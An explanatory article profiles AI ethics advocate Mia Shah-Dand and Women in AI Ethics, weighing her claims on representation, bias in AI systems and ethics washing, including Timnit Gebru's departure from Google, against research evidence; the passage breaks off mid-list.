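# Mia Shah-Dand on AI ethics, representation and AI risk

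## Who Mia Shah-Dand is and what she has written

Mia Shah-Dand, who also publishes as Mia Dand, is a technology consultant and the founder of Women in AI Ethics (WAIE), a volunteer-led initiative best known for its annual list of 100 women in the field. AI ethics is the study and practice of preventing harm and injustice from AI systems, such as bias, surveillance and exploitation. In essays and interviews since 2018, Shah-Dand has argued that the ethics of AI depends on whom the industry includes, pays and believes. She has also argued that talk of human extinction draws attention away from people AI already harms.

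She came to AI ethics from business. Her biography at the end of Lighthouse3's *12 Amazing Women in AI and Ethics to Follow in 2018* (2018) describes her as a marketing leader who had built and run technology programmes at Google, Symantec, HP and eBay. In Nordic Engineers' *Introducing Mia Dand, founder of Women in AI Ethics* (2022), an interview ahead of a robotics event in Copenhagen, she said she had led hundreds of projects inside large companies over more than a decade. She said her advocacy grew out of the barriers she had faced as a woman of colour and an immigrant in a male-dominated industry.

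Lighthouse3, Shah-Dand's own firm, began in the San Francisco Bay Area and advises large organisations on adopting new technologies. She is therefore both a critic of the technology industry and a supplier to it.

### From twelve names to a hundred

The list began as a blog post. On 19 February 2018, shortly before Women's History Month, Shah-Dand published short profiles of twelve women on the Lighthouse3 site. The post also ran on Medium, a blogging platform. The twelve included Joy Buolamwini, whose Algorithmic Justice League campaigns against bias in machine learning; Kate Crawford of the AI Now Institute; and Rumman Chowdhury, who led work on responsible AI at the consultancy Accenture. Shah-Dand asked readers to suggest others.

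Critics said that the selection favoured women in the United States. They had a point, since most of the twelve worked for American universities, companies or institutes. Shah-Dand conceded in her follow-up for Lighthouse3 that the first post had left out many deserving voices. She took nominations and credited five women in particular with putting forward their peers. She published the result, *100 Women in AI Ethics* (Dand, 2018), on 30 October. It lists a hundred women alphabetically by first name, without ranking them, and includes Twitter handles for most so that readers could follow them.

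Shah-Dand meant the list of 100 women as a rebuttal, according to Northeastern University's *Tina Eliassi-Rad Was Named One of the 100 Most Brilliant Women*. Women in AI Ethics' *5 Year Impact Report* (2024) reports that conference organisers and hiring managers, when asked about their all-male line-ups, would reply that they knew no qualified women. The list disproves that claim, but it is harder to say what else a list of names can achieve.

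The first hundred, in 2018, included some people from the research tradition whose priorities Shah-Dand would later attack. One was Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who studies how advanced AI might depart from its designers' intentions. Another was Rosie Campbell, assistant director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, which works on keeping powerful systems under human control. CHAI (2018) announced Campbell's inclusion the next day and described Shah-Dand as an influential technology blogger. The list also included Safiya Umoja Noble and Timnit Gebru, known for work on discrimination by search engines and face analysis respectively. Shah-Dand's introduction mentioned biased algorithms and "killer" robots together, and called for "safe, beneficial AI".

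An organisation soon formed around the list. Salesforce's *Inaugural Women in AI Ethics Summit* describes a meeting of about two dozen women from companies, non-profits and analyst firms on 19 December 2018, but WAIE's own chronology dates its first gatherings to 2019, in Oxford and Silicon Valley. In 2020 WAIE launched an online directory for recruiters and event organisers and ran a mentoring pilot with more than 130 participants in 23 countries. The directory had more than 900 entries by 2023, when WAIE began offering free AI classes at public libraries.

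WAIE is not a registered charity. It operates as a project of the Social Good Fund, a Californian non-profit, so that donors can deduct their gifts from tax. Lighthouse3's *About the Open directory of 100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics™* lists the firm itself, donations and ticket sales as the sources of funding. The first foundation grants, from the Ford Foundation and Omidyar Network, did not come until 2022. Other funders and sponsors include Microsoft, the Mozilla Foundation and two AI software firms, Dataiku and Fiddler AI.

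### The turn to advocacy and the six dimensions

In July 2020 Shah-Dand changed the initiative's mission from neutrality to advocacy. The selection rules reflect some of this change. The 2018 list required a person to identify as a woman, work primarily on the ethics of AI and promote that cause. For the 2025 edition, Women in AI Ethics also required candidates to promote diversity. The selectors gave priority to people from groups that the industry has marginalised, on grounds such as race, disability, age over forty, immigrant status, minority religion, low income or living outside the United States. Giving priority to people outside the United States seems to be a late response to the critics of the first twelve, as does the appointment of regional leaders in countries including India, France and Australia.

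Within weeks of the change, the organisers applied a similar test to speakers for Lighthouse3's *WOMEN IN AI ETHICS ANNUAL EVENT 2020* (2020), held that August. They looked for people with expertise who also represented or spoke up for an underrepresented group. A woman who does first-rate research on, say, privacy but takes no part in campaigns for diversity does not meet the list's criteria, so the hundred names are not a sample of who works in AI ethics.

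Shah-Dand set out her model of the field in a 2020 interview with Hessie Jones, a technology reporter. Jones was on the 2018 list and sits on WAIE's advisory board, so this was a conversation between allies. The model divides AI ethics into six dimensions, which Lighthouse3 describes in a sentence each:

- Commercial systems safety: guardrails for companies that develop autonomous systems and artificial agents.
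- Digital and physical safety: safeguards against deepfakes (fabricated images, audio or video of real people), bots, autonomous weapons and AI that acts on the body or brain.
- Fairness and accountability: models transparent enough for others to explain and challenge, so that they do not amplify the biases of their makers.
- Privacy and data rights: how developers gather data, whether people consent to its sharing, and how well its holders secure it.
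- Roles and rights: the disruption of jobs, rights and relationships as machines replace people or imitate them.
- Society and sustainability: access for marginalised groups, environmental damage and policy in the public interest.

The six dimensions overlap by design. Lighthouse3 gives the example of automation, arguing that a study of whether an intelligent system behaves ethically should also consider the workers the system displaces, who will need training for other jobs. Only some of the six are engineering problems, so a labour lawyer or an anthropologist can count as an expert in AI ethics without a computer science degree. WAIE's organisers have used the six headings to choose speakers and set the scope of the list.

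The model is less developed as a theory. Lighthouse3 says it came from an "extensive evaluation of the AI ecosystem" but doesn't describe the method. The model also gives no guidance on what to do when two of its dimensions conflict. For example, an auditor checking whether a hiring system disadvantages Black applicants usually needs data on applicants' race, but a strict view of privacy would stop the company from collecting such sensitive information.

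Human extinction does not have its own heading among the six, and in her later essays she disagrees with people who would put it first. Three terms recur in that dispute. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. Some researchers believe that AI systems beyond human control would pose one. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good, and part of it has spent a lot of money on research on risks from AI. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, largely because far more people may live in the future than are alive today.

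Concern about AI catastrophe, longtermism and effective altruism often go together, but they are separable. Someone who expects an AI catastrophe within twenty years can worry about it without being a longtermist, and many effective altruists give mainly to global health.

### The writings and how to read them

Most of Shah-Dand's essays appeared on Medium, and WAIE reposted them on its own blog among interviews, event notices and contributions by other people. The bylines there are unreliable, since many posts carry only the name "WAIE writer", including one that ends with her signature. Besides the essays, there are lists of recommended books and a series of career interviews called "I am the future of AI", which had more than forty stories by June 2023. She also told Nordic Engineers about a weekly newsletter on the ethics of AI and other new technologies. She wanted it to give politicians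 and ordinary readers a plain-language source independent of technology companies and the researchers they pay.

The main texts, in order of date, are these:

- 19 February 2018: the twelve profiles.
- 30 October 2018: the first list of one hundred.
- 2020: the interview with Hessie Jones on the six dimensions.
- Spring 2023: "Changing the things we cannot accept", prompted by Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google.
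- 12 September 2023: "The key issue at the heart of responsible AI — which humans matter?", which starts from a panel at the Toronto International Film Festival.
- 15 January 2024: "Ethics in the age of AI", on the surge of people adding "AI ethicist" to their professional titles.
- 1 April 2024: "I am giving up", a satire.
- May 2024: the founder's letter in WAIE's five-year report.

Several of these essays respond to events that had just happened, as does the rest of the Women in AI Ethics blog. Its posts include reactions to Google's firing of Timnit Gebru, a ban on discussing social issues at the software company Basecamp, and the release of OpenAI's image generator DALL·E. Because the essays respond to news, they are quick and pointed, but Shah-Dand seldom returns to an argument to answer objections, so readers have to assemble her position from pieces written for different occasions.

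These pieces are advocacy, not research papers, and their evidence varies in strength. In the 2022 interview, Shah-Dand said that every failure of AI "can be traced back to a lack of diversity" in the teams that built it, but she cited no study for this universal claim. The August 2022 essay that accompanied the "I am the future of AI" campaign bases one of its points on a small trial in which typing "computer scientist", "data scientist" and "expert" into a free image generator produced fuzzy pictures of white men. The result is plausible, but the essay doesn't give the number of images or compare them with the make-up of those professions. The founder's letter is better supported, citing the International Labour Organization for its opening figures on women's employment.

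Her texts are more reliable as testimony. She has spent years asking organisers why their panels had no women, and her first-hand account of their answers is useful. So are the accounts of participants in the mentoring pilot, who told WAIE that they had lost jobs, internships or academic places in the pandemic. Neither source can establish how common such experiences are or what causes them.

Her readership has been modest. Women in AI Ethics counted more than 55 stories and articles and some 28,000 article views in its first five years, or about 500 views each if both figures cover the same pieces. Her influence probably comes more from the list, the events and the people she has introduced to one another than from her essays.

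### Her current roles and the latest list

Shah-Dand did not resign from Women in AI Ethics (WAIE), although its *I am giving up* opens by announcing that she will step down and hand the initiative to "a well-rested cis white man". The postscript, which wishes everyone a happy April 1, shows that the announcement is a joke, but the text also makes a real complaint about years of unpaid work and about funders who prefer men with prestigious affiliations. Shah-Dand was on the selection committee for the 2025 list, and the Centre for Digital Humanities' *Iris Muis (Data School) in the Top 100 Brilliant Women* (2025) quotes her as WAIE's founder.

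She also remains chief executive of Lighthouse3. DeepFest, an AI conference where she spoke in 2025, places it in New York as well as California. She teaches AI literacy to underserved communities through the Brooklyn Public Library. She is a former member of the board of advisors to Carnegie Council's Artificial Intelligence & Equality Initiative, according to the council's profile page, *Mia Shah-Dand*.

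The 2025 list is the latest on WAIE's site. Nominations closed on 24 December 2024, and a committee of eight, who could not appear on the list themselves, had most of January to review them before the announcement planned for the 30th. *Giulia Trojano recognised in the 100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics™ 2025*, a notice from Hausfeld, the law firm where Trojano is an associate, reports that the committee considered 800 nominations.

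## Why she says representation is an ethical question

Representation is a group's share and standing among the people who build, study, fund and speak publicly about AI. Most arguments for improving it are about fair access to good jobs. Shah-Dand also treats it as an ethical question about the technology, because she thinks an industry that excludes people will build systems that harm them.

Her case rests on three claims. The first is that qualified women already work in AI, but the industry ignores their work or credits it to men. The second is that the industry reserves the word "expert" for people with elite technical credentials, which shuts out those with other training or first-hand experience of harm. The third is that AI systems fail because the people who build them are too alike. Each claim needs its own evidence, because someone could accept any one of them and reject the other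 two.

### Recognition and the pipeline

Shah-Dand told Nordic Engineers that women's work is "erased or attributed to men" because society treats men as the default experts. She is arguing against the pipeline explanation, which holds that few women work in AI because too few train for it. In her founder's letter for Women in AI Ethics, she wrote that the industry's focus on the pipeline "deflects attention" from the talented women it already overlooks.

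A well-known example is the who's who of the modern AI movement that the New York Times published in 2023. TIME's *How to Make AI More Diverse* counted twelve people on the list and no women. It omitted even Fei-Fei Li, whose collection of labelled photographs helped start the boom in image recognition. Brookings' *Recognizing the unhidden figures in AI* points out that the list did include executives such as Elon Musk and Satya Nadella. On 4 April 2024 Women in AI Ethics posted its own history, "The AI Ethics Revolution", a timeline of women's contributions. The post has no named author, but Shah-Dand's letter of the following month mentions an effort to document women's milestones, which probably refers to this timeline.

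A single all-male panel of five is weak evidence of bias. If women make up 23% of the qualified people and an organiser picks at random, such a panel will be all male 27% of the time. A list of twelve will be all male only about 4% of the time, but that chance rises to 14% if the newspaper was choosing among executives and women hold 15% of those posts. Shah-Dand's experience of hearing the same excuse from one organiser after another is therefore better evidence than any single list.

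The 23% comes from Zeki Research, which analyses data on scientific talent. A July 2024 post on the Women in AI Ethics blog, *Big Tech attracts top women in AI*, summarises Zeki's study of 133,000 researchers and engineers whose work appeared in the most prestigious AI conferences and journals. (The blog's index credits the post to Michael Cuenco, but its authorship is unclear because it is written in the first person and carries an image credit to Shah-Dand's firm.) The women had much the same qualifications as the men, and 62% of the women held a doctorate. Yet according to HR Dive, Zeki estimated that women receive 30% less visibility and recognition than their peers as their careers progress.

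That supports the first half of the recognition claim, with some reservations. Zeki measures visibility with its own index. Many of the women leave large companies within two years, which could make them less visible even if nobody undervalued their work. The sample also leaves out the lawyers and anthropologists whom WAIE counts as experts.

In *Women Are Credited Less in Science than Men* (2022), Matthew Ross and colleagues compared administrative records of who worked on American university research teams with the names on the resulting papers. They found that women were about 13% less likely than men to be named as authors. This bears more directly on whether men receive the credit for women's work, which Zeki did not measure. The data cover many sciences, so the gap in AI could be larger or smaller.

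The pipeline still explains much of women's underrepresentation. TIME reports that women earned 21.3% of North American doctorates in AI in 2021. That is close to their share of Zeki's sample, so perfectly fair hiring from that pool would leave women's share of the research field about the same.

Women make up a clearly smaller share of staff at some of the most prestigious employers than of the people available to hire. In Zeki's data, they were about 22% of scientists and engineers in major American university AI labs, but 15% at Stanford, 13% at MIT and 12% at Berkeley. *Discriminating Systems* (West, Whittaker and Crawford, 2019) found a similar pattern in companies. Women were then 18% of authors at leading AI conferences, but 15% of AI research staff at Facebook and 10% at Google.

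West and colleagues blame harassment, unfair pay and exclusionary hiring for driving women out or keeping them away. They add that decades of research on the pipeline have brought no substantial progress, which they take as a sign that the industry is working on the wrong problem. The lack of progress could also mean that programmes to train more women were too small or began too late, in which case a shortage of trained women would still be the main constraint.

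More recent figures mostly cover technology as a whole. McKinsey's *Women in tech and AI in Europe* tracks women's share from school to work. Girls make up about half of the pupils with the relevant abilities early in high school. Women are about a third of bachelor's students in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and they held 19% of technical jobs in 2025. About 18 points of that 31-point fall occur by entry to university, and about 13 occur afterwards.

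The pipeline explanation fits only the earlier drop well, but the later drop still has some innocent causes. A biology graduate may never have wanted a job in software, and today's workforce includes people who graduated when fewer women studied these subjects.

The shortage of women in senior roles is harder to explain by a lack of training. NC TECH (2025) reports that women and non-binary people make up about 28% of the American technology workforce and 15% of its executives, and cites research that half of the women in technical roles leave them by the age of 35. More graduates won't help much if they leave in mid-career. Fortune (2025) found that women ran nine of the fifty large American companies most advanced in adopting AI, or 18%, compared with 11% of the Fortune 500. But these companies are in industries such as banking and defence, and their chief executives don't decide how the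 leading models are built.

In DeepDive's 2025 interview *AI Ethics*, Shah-Dand called funding for start-ups led by women "dismal". A British figure supports her: the Alan Turing Institute reported in 2023 that all-female founding teams had won about 2% of venture capital deals for AI start-ups over roughly a decade. To show investor bias, one would also need to know how many such teams had sought funding.

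Shah-Dand is right that training more women would not be enough. But more than half of the European gap arises before anyone applies for a job, so a campaign that dealt only with recognition would leave most of it in place.

### Who counts as an expert

Shah-Dand's criticism extends beyond gender to the kinds of expertise the industry values. In the founder's letter, she argued that the industry ranks the humanities and social sciences, where more women work, below engineering and computer science. She told DeepDive that the standards for technical competence are outdated, and that hospitals and schools should listen to nurses and teachers instead of "parachuting technologists" in.

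The Women in AI Ethics (WAIE) blog makes the same case in unsigned posts. "AI for everyone or AI for the chosen few?" opens with the common belief that the public should leave technology to technologists because it is all maths and science. WAIE also published a list of eight responsible AI jobs that require no degree in computing or engineering.

The firmest statement on the subject from Women in AI Ethics is "Ethics in the age of AI" (January 2024), which its Board of Advisors signed but Shah-Dand did not. The board rejects the idea that AI ethics is a technical problem for people with "the right pedigree and elite credentials".

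Some historical evidence suggests that definitions of expertise can be circular. The historian Joy Lisi Rankin describes how companies in the 1960s chose programmers using personality profiles that reflected their existing employees. A supposed lack of interest in other people became part of the profile, and employers hired more people who fitted it. Popular culture has reinforced the image. Researchers at the University of Cambridge found that only 9 of 116 AI professionals in influential films (8%) were women. They put the share in the real AI workforce at 22%.

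The most detailed evidence about ethics work itself comes from David Gray Widder's *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024). Between 2021 and 2023, Widder interviewed 75 people who build, study or campaign about technology, mostly in North America and Europe, to learn which kinds of ethical concern their colleagues took seriously. They included 57 men, 13 women, four non-binary people and one person who did not give a gender.

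Many of his interviewees saw ethics paperwork as a chore that delayed the real work of building systems. After one woman, a machine learning engineer, worked out the steps for releasing a product, her team left the job to her every time. Others tried to raise the status of ethics by making it look more like engineering. One engineer disliked model cards, short documents describing how a model works and where it might cause harm, because two people could fill them in differently. His team was automating them so that software would calculate the answers.

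Concerns based on personal experience did worse. A woman of colour who worked on virtual reality noticed that the system gave her white hands. She asked for a choice of skin colours and for controls that a person with one hand could use. She first cited published research on the commercial benefits of diversity, and when that failed, she described her own experience with the product. Her colleagues replied that nobody had asked for such features. The team eventually made the hands grey for everyone, which she disliked.

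Widder found his interviewees partly through personal referrals and did not ask them all the same questions, so his study shows how a team can dismiss this kind of knowledge, but not how often teams do. It supports Shah-Dand most strongly on the treatment of lived experience. It supports her less directly on elite credentials, because the engineer whose team left her the paperwork had a master's degree and the right job title.

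Some technical standards are worth keeping. If a hospital installs software to warn of infections, a nurse may see that the warnings arrive after the doctors have gone home, which the developers could easily miss. But she can't tell from the ward whether the software misses more infections in one group of patients than in another, or whether the fault lies in the training data. To compare the groups, someone has to count the missed infections. Personal experience is often the best way to discover a problem, but a poor way to measure how common it is or to find its cause.

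Shah-Dand's favourite example, Joy Buolamwini's research on face analysis, drew on both lived experience and technical expertise. Buolamwini began the work after face analysis software failed to detect her own dark-skinned face. Widder observes that the research became influential partly because it measured the disparity. Buolamwini worked at MIT and her co-author Timnit Gebru at Microsoft, so both had elite credentials when they made the field's most famous challenge to the technical elite.

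### Does a lack of diversity make AI fail?

In 2022, Shah-Dand blamed every AI failure on a lack of diversity, giving image recognition, hiring systems and predictive models as examples. She was more careful in 2025, when she told DeepDive that underrepresentation "shows up as bias in AI models". Gebru has suggested one way this could happen. She argues that scientists who think of themselves as objective are less likely to examine the prejudices of their time that they may be building into their work.

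The study Shah-Dand cites is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Buolamwini and Gebru tested software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. The software was made by IBM, Microsoft and Face++, according to Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*. Existing collections of photographs had too few dark-skinned women for a fair test. According to Mozilla Foundation's *The unseen Black faces of AI algorithms*, the researchers therefore compiled a more varied set of 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They labelled each face by gender and skin type and calculated the error rate for each combination. Her Campus reports that one system had an error rate of about a third for darker-skinned women and below 1% for lighter-skinned men.

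An invented example shows how a company could miss a gap of this size. Suppose a test set has 2,000 faces, and the software is wrong on 35% of the 100 faces from one group and 1% of the other 1,900. That makes 35 errors in the small group and 19 in the large one, for an overall error rate of 54 out of 2,000, or 2.7%. A customer who sees only that the product is 97.3% accurate can't tell that it fails one group more than a third of the time.

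The arithmetic shows that someone has to check the results for each group separately, but not that the team's make-up caused the fault, since any team could run the check or forget to. *Gender Shades* did not examine who had built the three systems, so it can't establish the causal claim that Shah-Dand draws from it.

Buolamwini and Deborah Raji's follow-up study, *Actionable Auditing* (2019), also complicates her claim. They repeated the test and found that all three companies had released new versions with far fewer errors on darker-skinned women. Amazon's software, which the original study had not covered, had disparities like those in the first test. The three companies made their improvements within about a year, and their workforces can't have changed much in that time. This suggests that much the same teams could correct the fault once outsiders had measured and publicized it. IBM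 stopped selling general-purpose face recognition in 2020, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw the feature that guesses gender.

Training data is the main rival explanation. Her Campus gives the example of a recruiting tool that Amazon reportedly abandoned because it marked down CVs containing the word "women's". The tool had learned from ten years of applications, mostly from men. A more varied team might have spotted the danger sooner, but the same data would still have pushed its model towards the same bias. Diversity matters here at an earlier stage, because the data reflected who had worked in the industry over the previous decade.

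When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested face-recognition algorithms in 2019, many of them wrongly matched pairs of East Asian faces far more often than pairs of white faces. Some algorithms from Asian developers did not have this gap, which suggests that where a system comes from can matter. The institute did not test why, but it named the training data as one possible reason.

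In *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?* (2020), Bo Cowgill and colleagues used an experiment to separate the two explanations. About 400 AI engineers each wrote an algorithm to predict people's performance in mathematics. The researchers randomly varied the quality of the training data, the engineers' incentives, and whether the engineers received reminders or technical advice about bias. They checked 8.2 million predictions against the real results of some 20,000 people. They found that biased data was the main cause of biased predictions, and found no evidence that women or members of minorities wrote less biased code than their colleagues.

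The same experiment does provide some evidence in favor of mixed teams. Engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors, so combining predictions from different groups improved accuracy. Say one engineer's model rates a student six points too high and another's rates her four points too low. Their average is one point too high. If both models had been six points too high, averaging would not have helped.

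The study is strong evidence against the idea that a programmer's identity determines the bias in her code, but it leaves some questions about teams open. Its engineers worked alone, on a task and data that the researchers gave them. In practice, developers also decide what to build, whose data to collect and which groups to test before release. A colleague with different experience seems most likely to make a difference in those decisions.

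The claim about "every failure" is therefore false. A chatbot that invents a court case, for example, can mislead users of every background, and nothing about the fault suggests that it came from its makers' identity. The weaker claim, that diverse teams notice more problems, is plausible and has some evidence behind it. But hiring people who will notice problems does little good unless they also have the authority to get them fixed. The virtual reality developer noticed the fault, but her team declined to make the change she wanted. Shah-Dand's emphasis on leadership roles thus makes more sense than simply counting the women on a team.

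### What a list can do

WAIE's main remedy is still the annual list, which counters the excuse that there are no qualified women and spreads attention more widely. WAIE's five-year report explains that organisers often ask for introductions to the same handful of famous women, which is partly why the list names a hundred new people each year. The list also gives employers something to celebrate. When two researchers at Cambridge's Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy made the 2023 list, the centre announced it and its director praised them as "globally recognised leaders". The list has therefore become a credential, with different entry requirements from a computer science degree.

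The list can't change who hires, promotes or funds people. WAIE has published no comparison showing that the women on it later received more invitations or better jobs than similar women who were not. WAIE admits that such lists are subject to self-selection and are out of date as soon as they appear.

The board issued a statement in January 2024 after the press took an interest in the list because of allegations about the personal conduct of one person on an earlier edition. The board said that each list reflects people's professional achievements and publicly stated values at a particular time, and that it could not know anyone's private beliefs or predict their behaviour. It promised to reconsider a selection if a nominee's words or actions no longer matched the community's values. It also objected that people use the actions of a few women to justify excluding all women.

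This is a reasonable defence, since allegations about one person have no bearing on the work of the others. It also means that conference organisers who use the list as a shortlist should bear in mind that a place on it is evidence of a public record, not a guarantee of character.

Choosing people by their public record also disadvantages some of those Shah-Dand most wants to help. A committee can find researchers and campaigners because they publish, give talks and post online, but an engineer who objects to a product in an internal meeting and is overruled may leave no public trace.

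## Ethics washing and who pays for ethics work

Many technology companies employ people to raise ethical objections before a product goes on sale. Ethics washing means presenting a company as ethical through statements, boards or hires that do not change what it does. The term is a label for Shah-Dand's argument, but her own words in 2020 were "token gestures" and "performative activism".

Definitions differ on whether ethics washing has to be insincere. Carnegie Council defines it as feigning ethical consideration to improve one's image, so a company that means well cannot be guilty of it. Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025), in *How Can We Know if You are Serious*, define it as signalling a commitment to ethics without doing enough to match it. They prefer a test of behaviour because outsiders can observe what a company does but not what its executives intend.

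A company with two reviewers for a hundred AI products is ethics washing, by the behavioural definition, if it advertises all hundred as responsible AI, however sincere the reviewers are. If it instead tells the public that they check a few of the riskiest products, its ethics work is weak but honest. A company that does harm and never boasts about its ethics may be worse than either, but it is not ethics washing.

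Biddle and colleagues also offer a test for whether an ethics office is merely symbolic. An office has power if it helps the organisation cope with uncertainty, is hard to replace, and is so central that closing it would quickly disrupt the main work. Google's external advisory council on AI, announced in March 2019, was unlikely to pass, because its unpaid members would have met four times a year and Google's developers could have ignored their advice. Google dissolved the council after nine days because of criticism of its membership.

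### Money and influence

Shah-Dand's charge of ethics washing covers more than advertising. In August 2020 she told Hessie Jones that technology giants use "their deep pockets to influence tech-friendly policies and research". She also accused prestigious institutions of using their endowments to control the debate while doing little to include people of colour. By the end of that year she had a prominent example of a company getting rid of an insider who objected.

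There is good evidence that technology companies fund ethics researchers. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) compares the technology industry's funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. Sirota, in *Big Tech Is The New Big Tobacco*, quotes its finding that 58% of the AI ethics faculty it studied looked to large technology companies for money. The figure is several years old, and it does not show that the money changed anyone's conclusions, since a professor could accept a Google grant and still publish a paper attacking Google.

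Funders can also influence research without changing anyone's mind. *The Grey Hoodie Project* argues that companies can use grants to steer which questions scientists ask and to find academics who are already receptive. If a company supports only researchers who think the industry can regulate itself, those researchers will have more students and more conferences, and their view will look more popular than it is.

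The Intercept (2019) similarly accused the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) of lending credibility to the idea that large technology companies could police their own AI, just as critics were calling for laws. The accusation fits Shah-Dand's complaint about elite institutions, though a university can also favour self-regulation without being paid to.

### Timnit Gebru's departure from Google

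In 2020 Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. She and several co-authors had submitted a conference paper on the risks of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. Google was already using such a model in its search engine.

Simonite (2021) reports in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* that a week before Thanksgiving, Google executive Megan Kacholia told Gebru to retract the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it. Kacholia sent Gebru's manager a list of the paper's supposed faults and told him to read it to Gebru without giving her a copy. Gebru replied with six pages of explanations and questions. In her next message, Kacholia asked Gebru to confirm that she had complied.

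On 1 December Gebru emailed an offer to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and made future reviews more transparent. Otherwise, she said, she would leave once her team was ready. The same day, she emailed an internal mailing list for women, saying that the company was silencing marginalised people and that its diversity work was a waste of time. The next day, Kacholia rejected the offer and ended Gebru's employment immediately, citing parts of the email to the list.

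Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* includes Gebru's email to the list and a message to staff from Jeff Dean, then Google's head of research, giving Google's side. Dean wrote that reviewers needed two weeks but had received the paper a day before the deadline, and that the authors submitted it without waiting for their comments. He said the paper ignored recent research on making large models more efficient and less biased. In his account, Gebru threatened to resign unless Google met her conditions, and Google accepted her resignation.

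Gebru says Google fired her. She wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before starting it and sent it to more than thirty researchers for comment. She told MIT Technology Review that the paper cited 128 works and that she had never seen the process managers used to stop it. She did not think the paper alone explained what happened.

"Resignation" is a poor description of these events. Gebru offered to leave later if the talks failed, but Google removed her immediately and cited her conduct as a reason. It is harder to say who broke the review rules, since Dean acknowledged that someone had approved the paper before the authors submitted it. Even if they missed a deadline, that would not explain why Google refused to let Gebru read the criticisms of her work.

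By 15 December more than 2,600 Google employees had signed a petition in protest. Google fired Mitchell the following February. She had used an automated script to collect her notes on alleged discrimination at the company, and Google accused her of taking confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Fortune (2021) reports that on the day Google fired Mitchell, the head of its research division acknowledged to staff that the company should have handled Gebru's case with "more sensitivity".

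Women in AI Ethics published "We Stand With Timnit" on 4 December 2020. The post names no author, but it describes planning the organisation's summit in the first person, so Shah-Dand probably wrote it. Its first sentence describes Timnit Gebru's departure as a firing. Shah-Dand's signed newsletter for Lighthouse3 that month had a section headed "The AI Ethics Crisis", which linked to articles about companies silencing critics of their most profitable systems and about the credibility of research that those companies fund. Gebru has also spoken at Women in AI Ethics events, and Shah-Dand named her first when DeepDive asked in 2025 for three women everyone should listen to.

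The case supports Shah-Dand's argument about power more than it supports the claim that the team was only for show. Gebru said that other teams had inundated hers with requests and that senior people in Google's cloud business respected her team's leaders. Yet Google removed both within three months without any obvious disruption to its main work.

### Who gets funded and believed

Gebru was paid for her ethics work, but "I am giving up", an April Fools' satire that Women in AI Ethics posted in 2024, is about people who do such work for nothing. In it, Shah-Dand describes the ideal successor as a man with a prestigious affiliation and a profile in the New York Times or a similar outlet. He has hired diverse leaders, but only into "secondary positions", and he can find "a comfortable middle ground on all ethical issues". He doesn't need first-hand experience of the problems. Shah-Dand adds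 that an AI agent will handle any questions about the appointment.

The joke implies that ethics washing can happen without anyone planning it. If funders and journalists favour people who offend nobody, the best-known ethicists will tend to be those least likely to object to a product. This is plausible, but satire can't show how often it happens.

Volunteers at Women in AI Ethics (WAIE) do the kind of unpaid work Shah-Dand has in mind, and the group's five-year report gives their total hours as an infinity sign. Gebru's email describes another kind of unpaid work, done on top of a salaried job. Colleagues kept asking her to help with diversity programmes even while she was in conflict with the company. But neither Shah-Dand nor WAIE has published figures on hours and pay that would show that women's ethics work is largely unpaid across the field.

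In the five-year report, Shah-Dand complained that "heavily funded mostly male-led organizations" were drowning out ethical voices with hype, but she did not name the organisations or say how much funding they received. Fast Company looked at one grant programme, run by the US National Science Foundation and Amazon, and found that nine of the first ten lead investigators were men and all ten were white or Asian.

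Ten grants, like one all-male panel, are too few to show bias. If 23% of applicants were women, a random draw would give them one grant or none about 29% of the time. The lack of Black recipients is similarly hard to interpret because the field had few Black researchers, although that shortage is part of what Shah-Dand objects to. One programme also can't show how foundations divide their money between research on present-day harms and research on catastrophic risks, or how much of either goes to women.

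### AI as an ordinary product

Shah-Dand wants companies to hold AI to the rules they already apply to other products, instead of making special ethical promises. She said this in *Let's talk AI ethics*, a 2024 podcast interview for Schneider Electric, which sells energy management and automation technology.

Shah-Dand advises companies to ask first whether an AI tool helps with any of their business goals. They should then apply the law and their existing privacy and compliance policies, and look for gaps that the tool exposes. They should involve lawyers from the start, since companies usually call them only after something has gone wrong. They should also include the staff whose work the tool affects, such as recruiters in the case of hiring software. Before wider use, they should test the vendor's claims and run a pilot. If the vendor promised 90% accuracy and the company measured 75%,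 it should reject the product.

Shah-Dand argued that AI vendors release products with known flaws, call the errors "hallucinations" and leave customers to deal with them. She asked the interviewer, "Would you buy a car without a seat belt?" and said businesses would not have accepted this from software ten years earlier.

This standard makes ethics washing harder, because a buyer can check a figure for accuracy more easily than a statement of values. It also gives people outside the ethics team a reason to care. Shah-Dand said her clients were abandoning AI projects that brought no return, so even a company with no interest in ethics might want the tests.

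The comparison with cars is imperfect, though, because a seat belt protects the person who buys the car, while hiring software can harm applicants who had no say in buying it. An employer might be satisfied with a tool that saves money and wrongly rejects some good candidates. Consulting the recruiters would not necessarily protect those applicants, and a tool that is 90% accurate overall could do much worse for one group. Shah-Dand knows this danger and has trained human resources staff to spot it, for example where a system penalises people from certain postcodes. The history of seat belts also suggests that careful buying is not enough, since American federal law has required them in new cars since 1968.

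### What ethics teams can do

Shah-Dand's standard assumes that someone inside the company can insist on the tests. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people to find out whether that is so. Most worked, or had worked, on responsible AI at technology companies. They described three main obstacles:

- Product launches came first. Managers often consulted the ethics staff just before a deadline, when changes were expensive.
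- Companies rewarded measurable results such as revenue and user numbers. Engineers asked the ethics staff whether a fairness score of 80% or 85% would do, and often there was no clear answer.
- Frequent reorganisations broke up working relationships. One intern had three bosses in three months.

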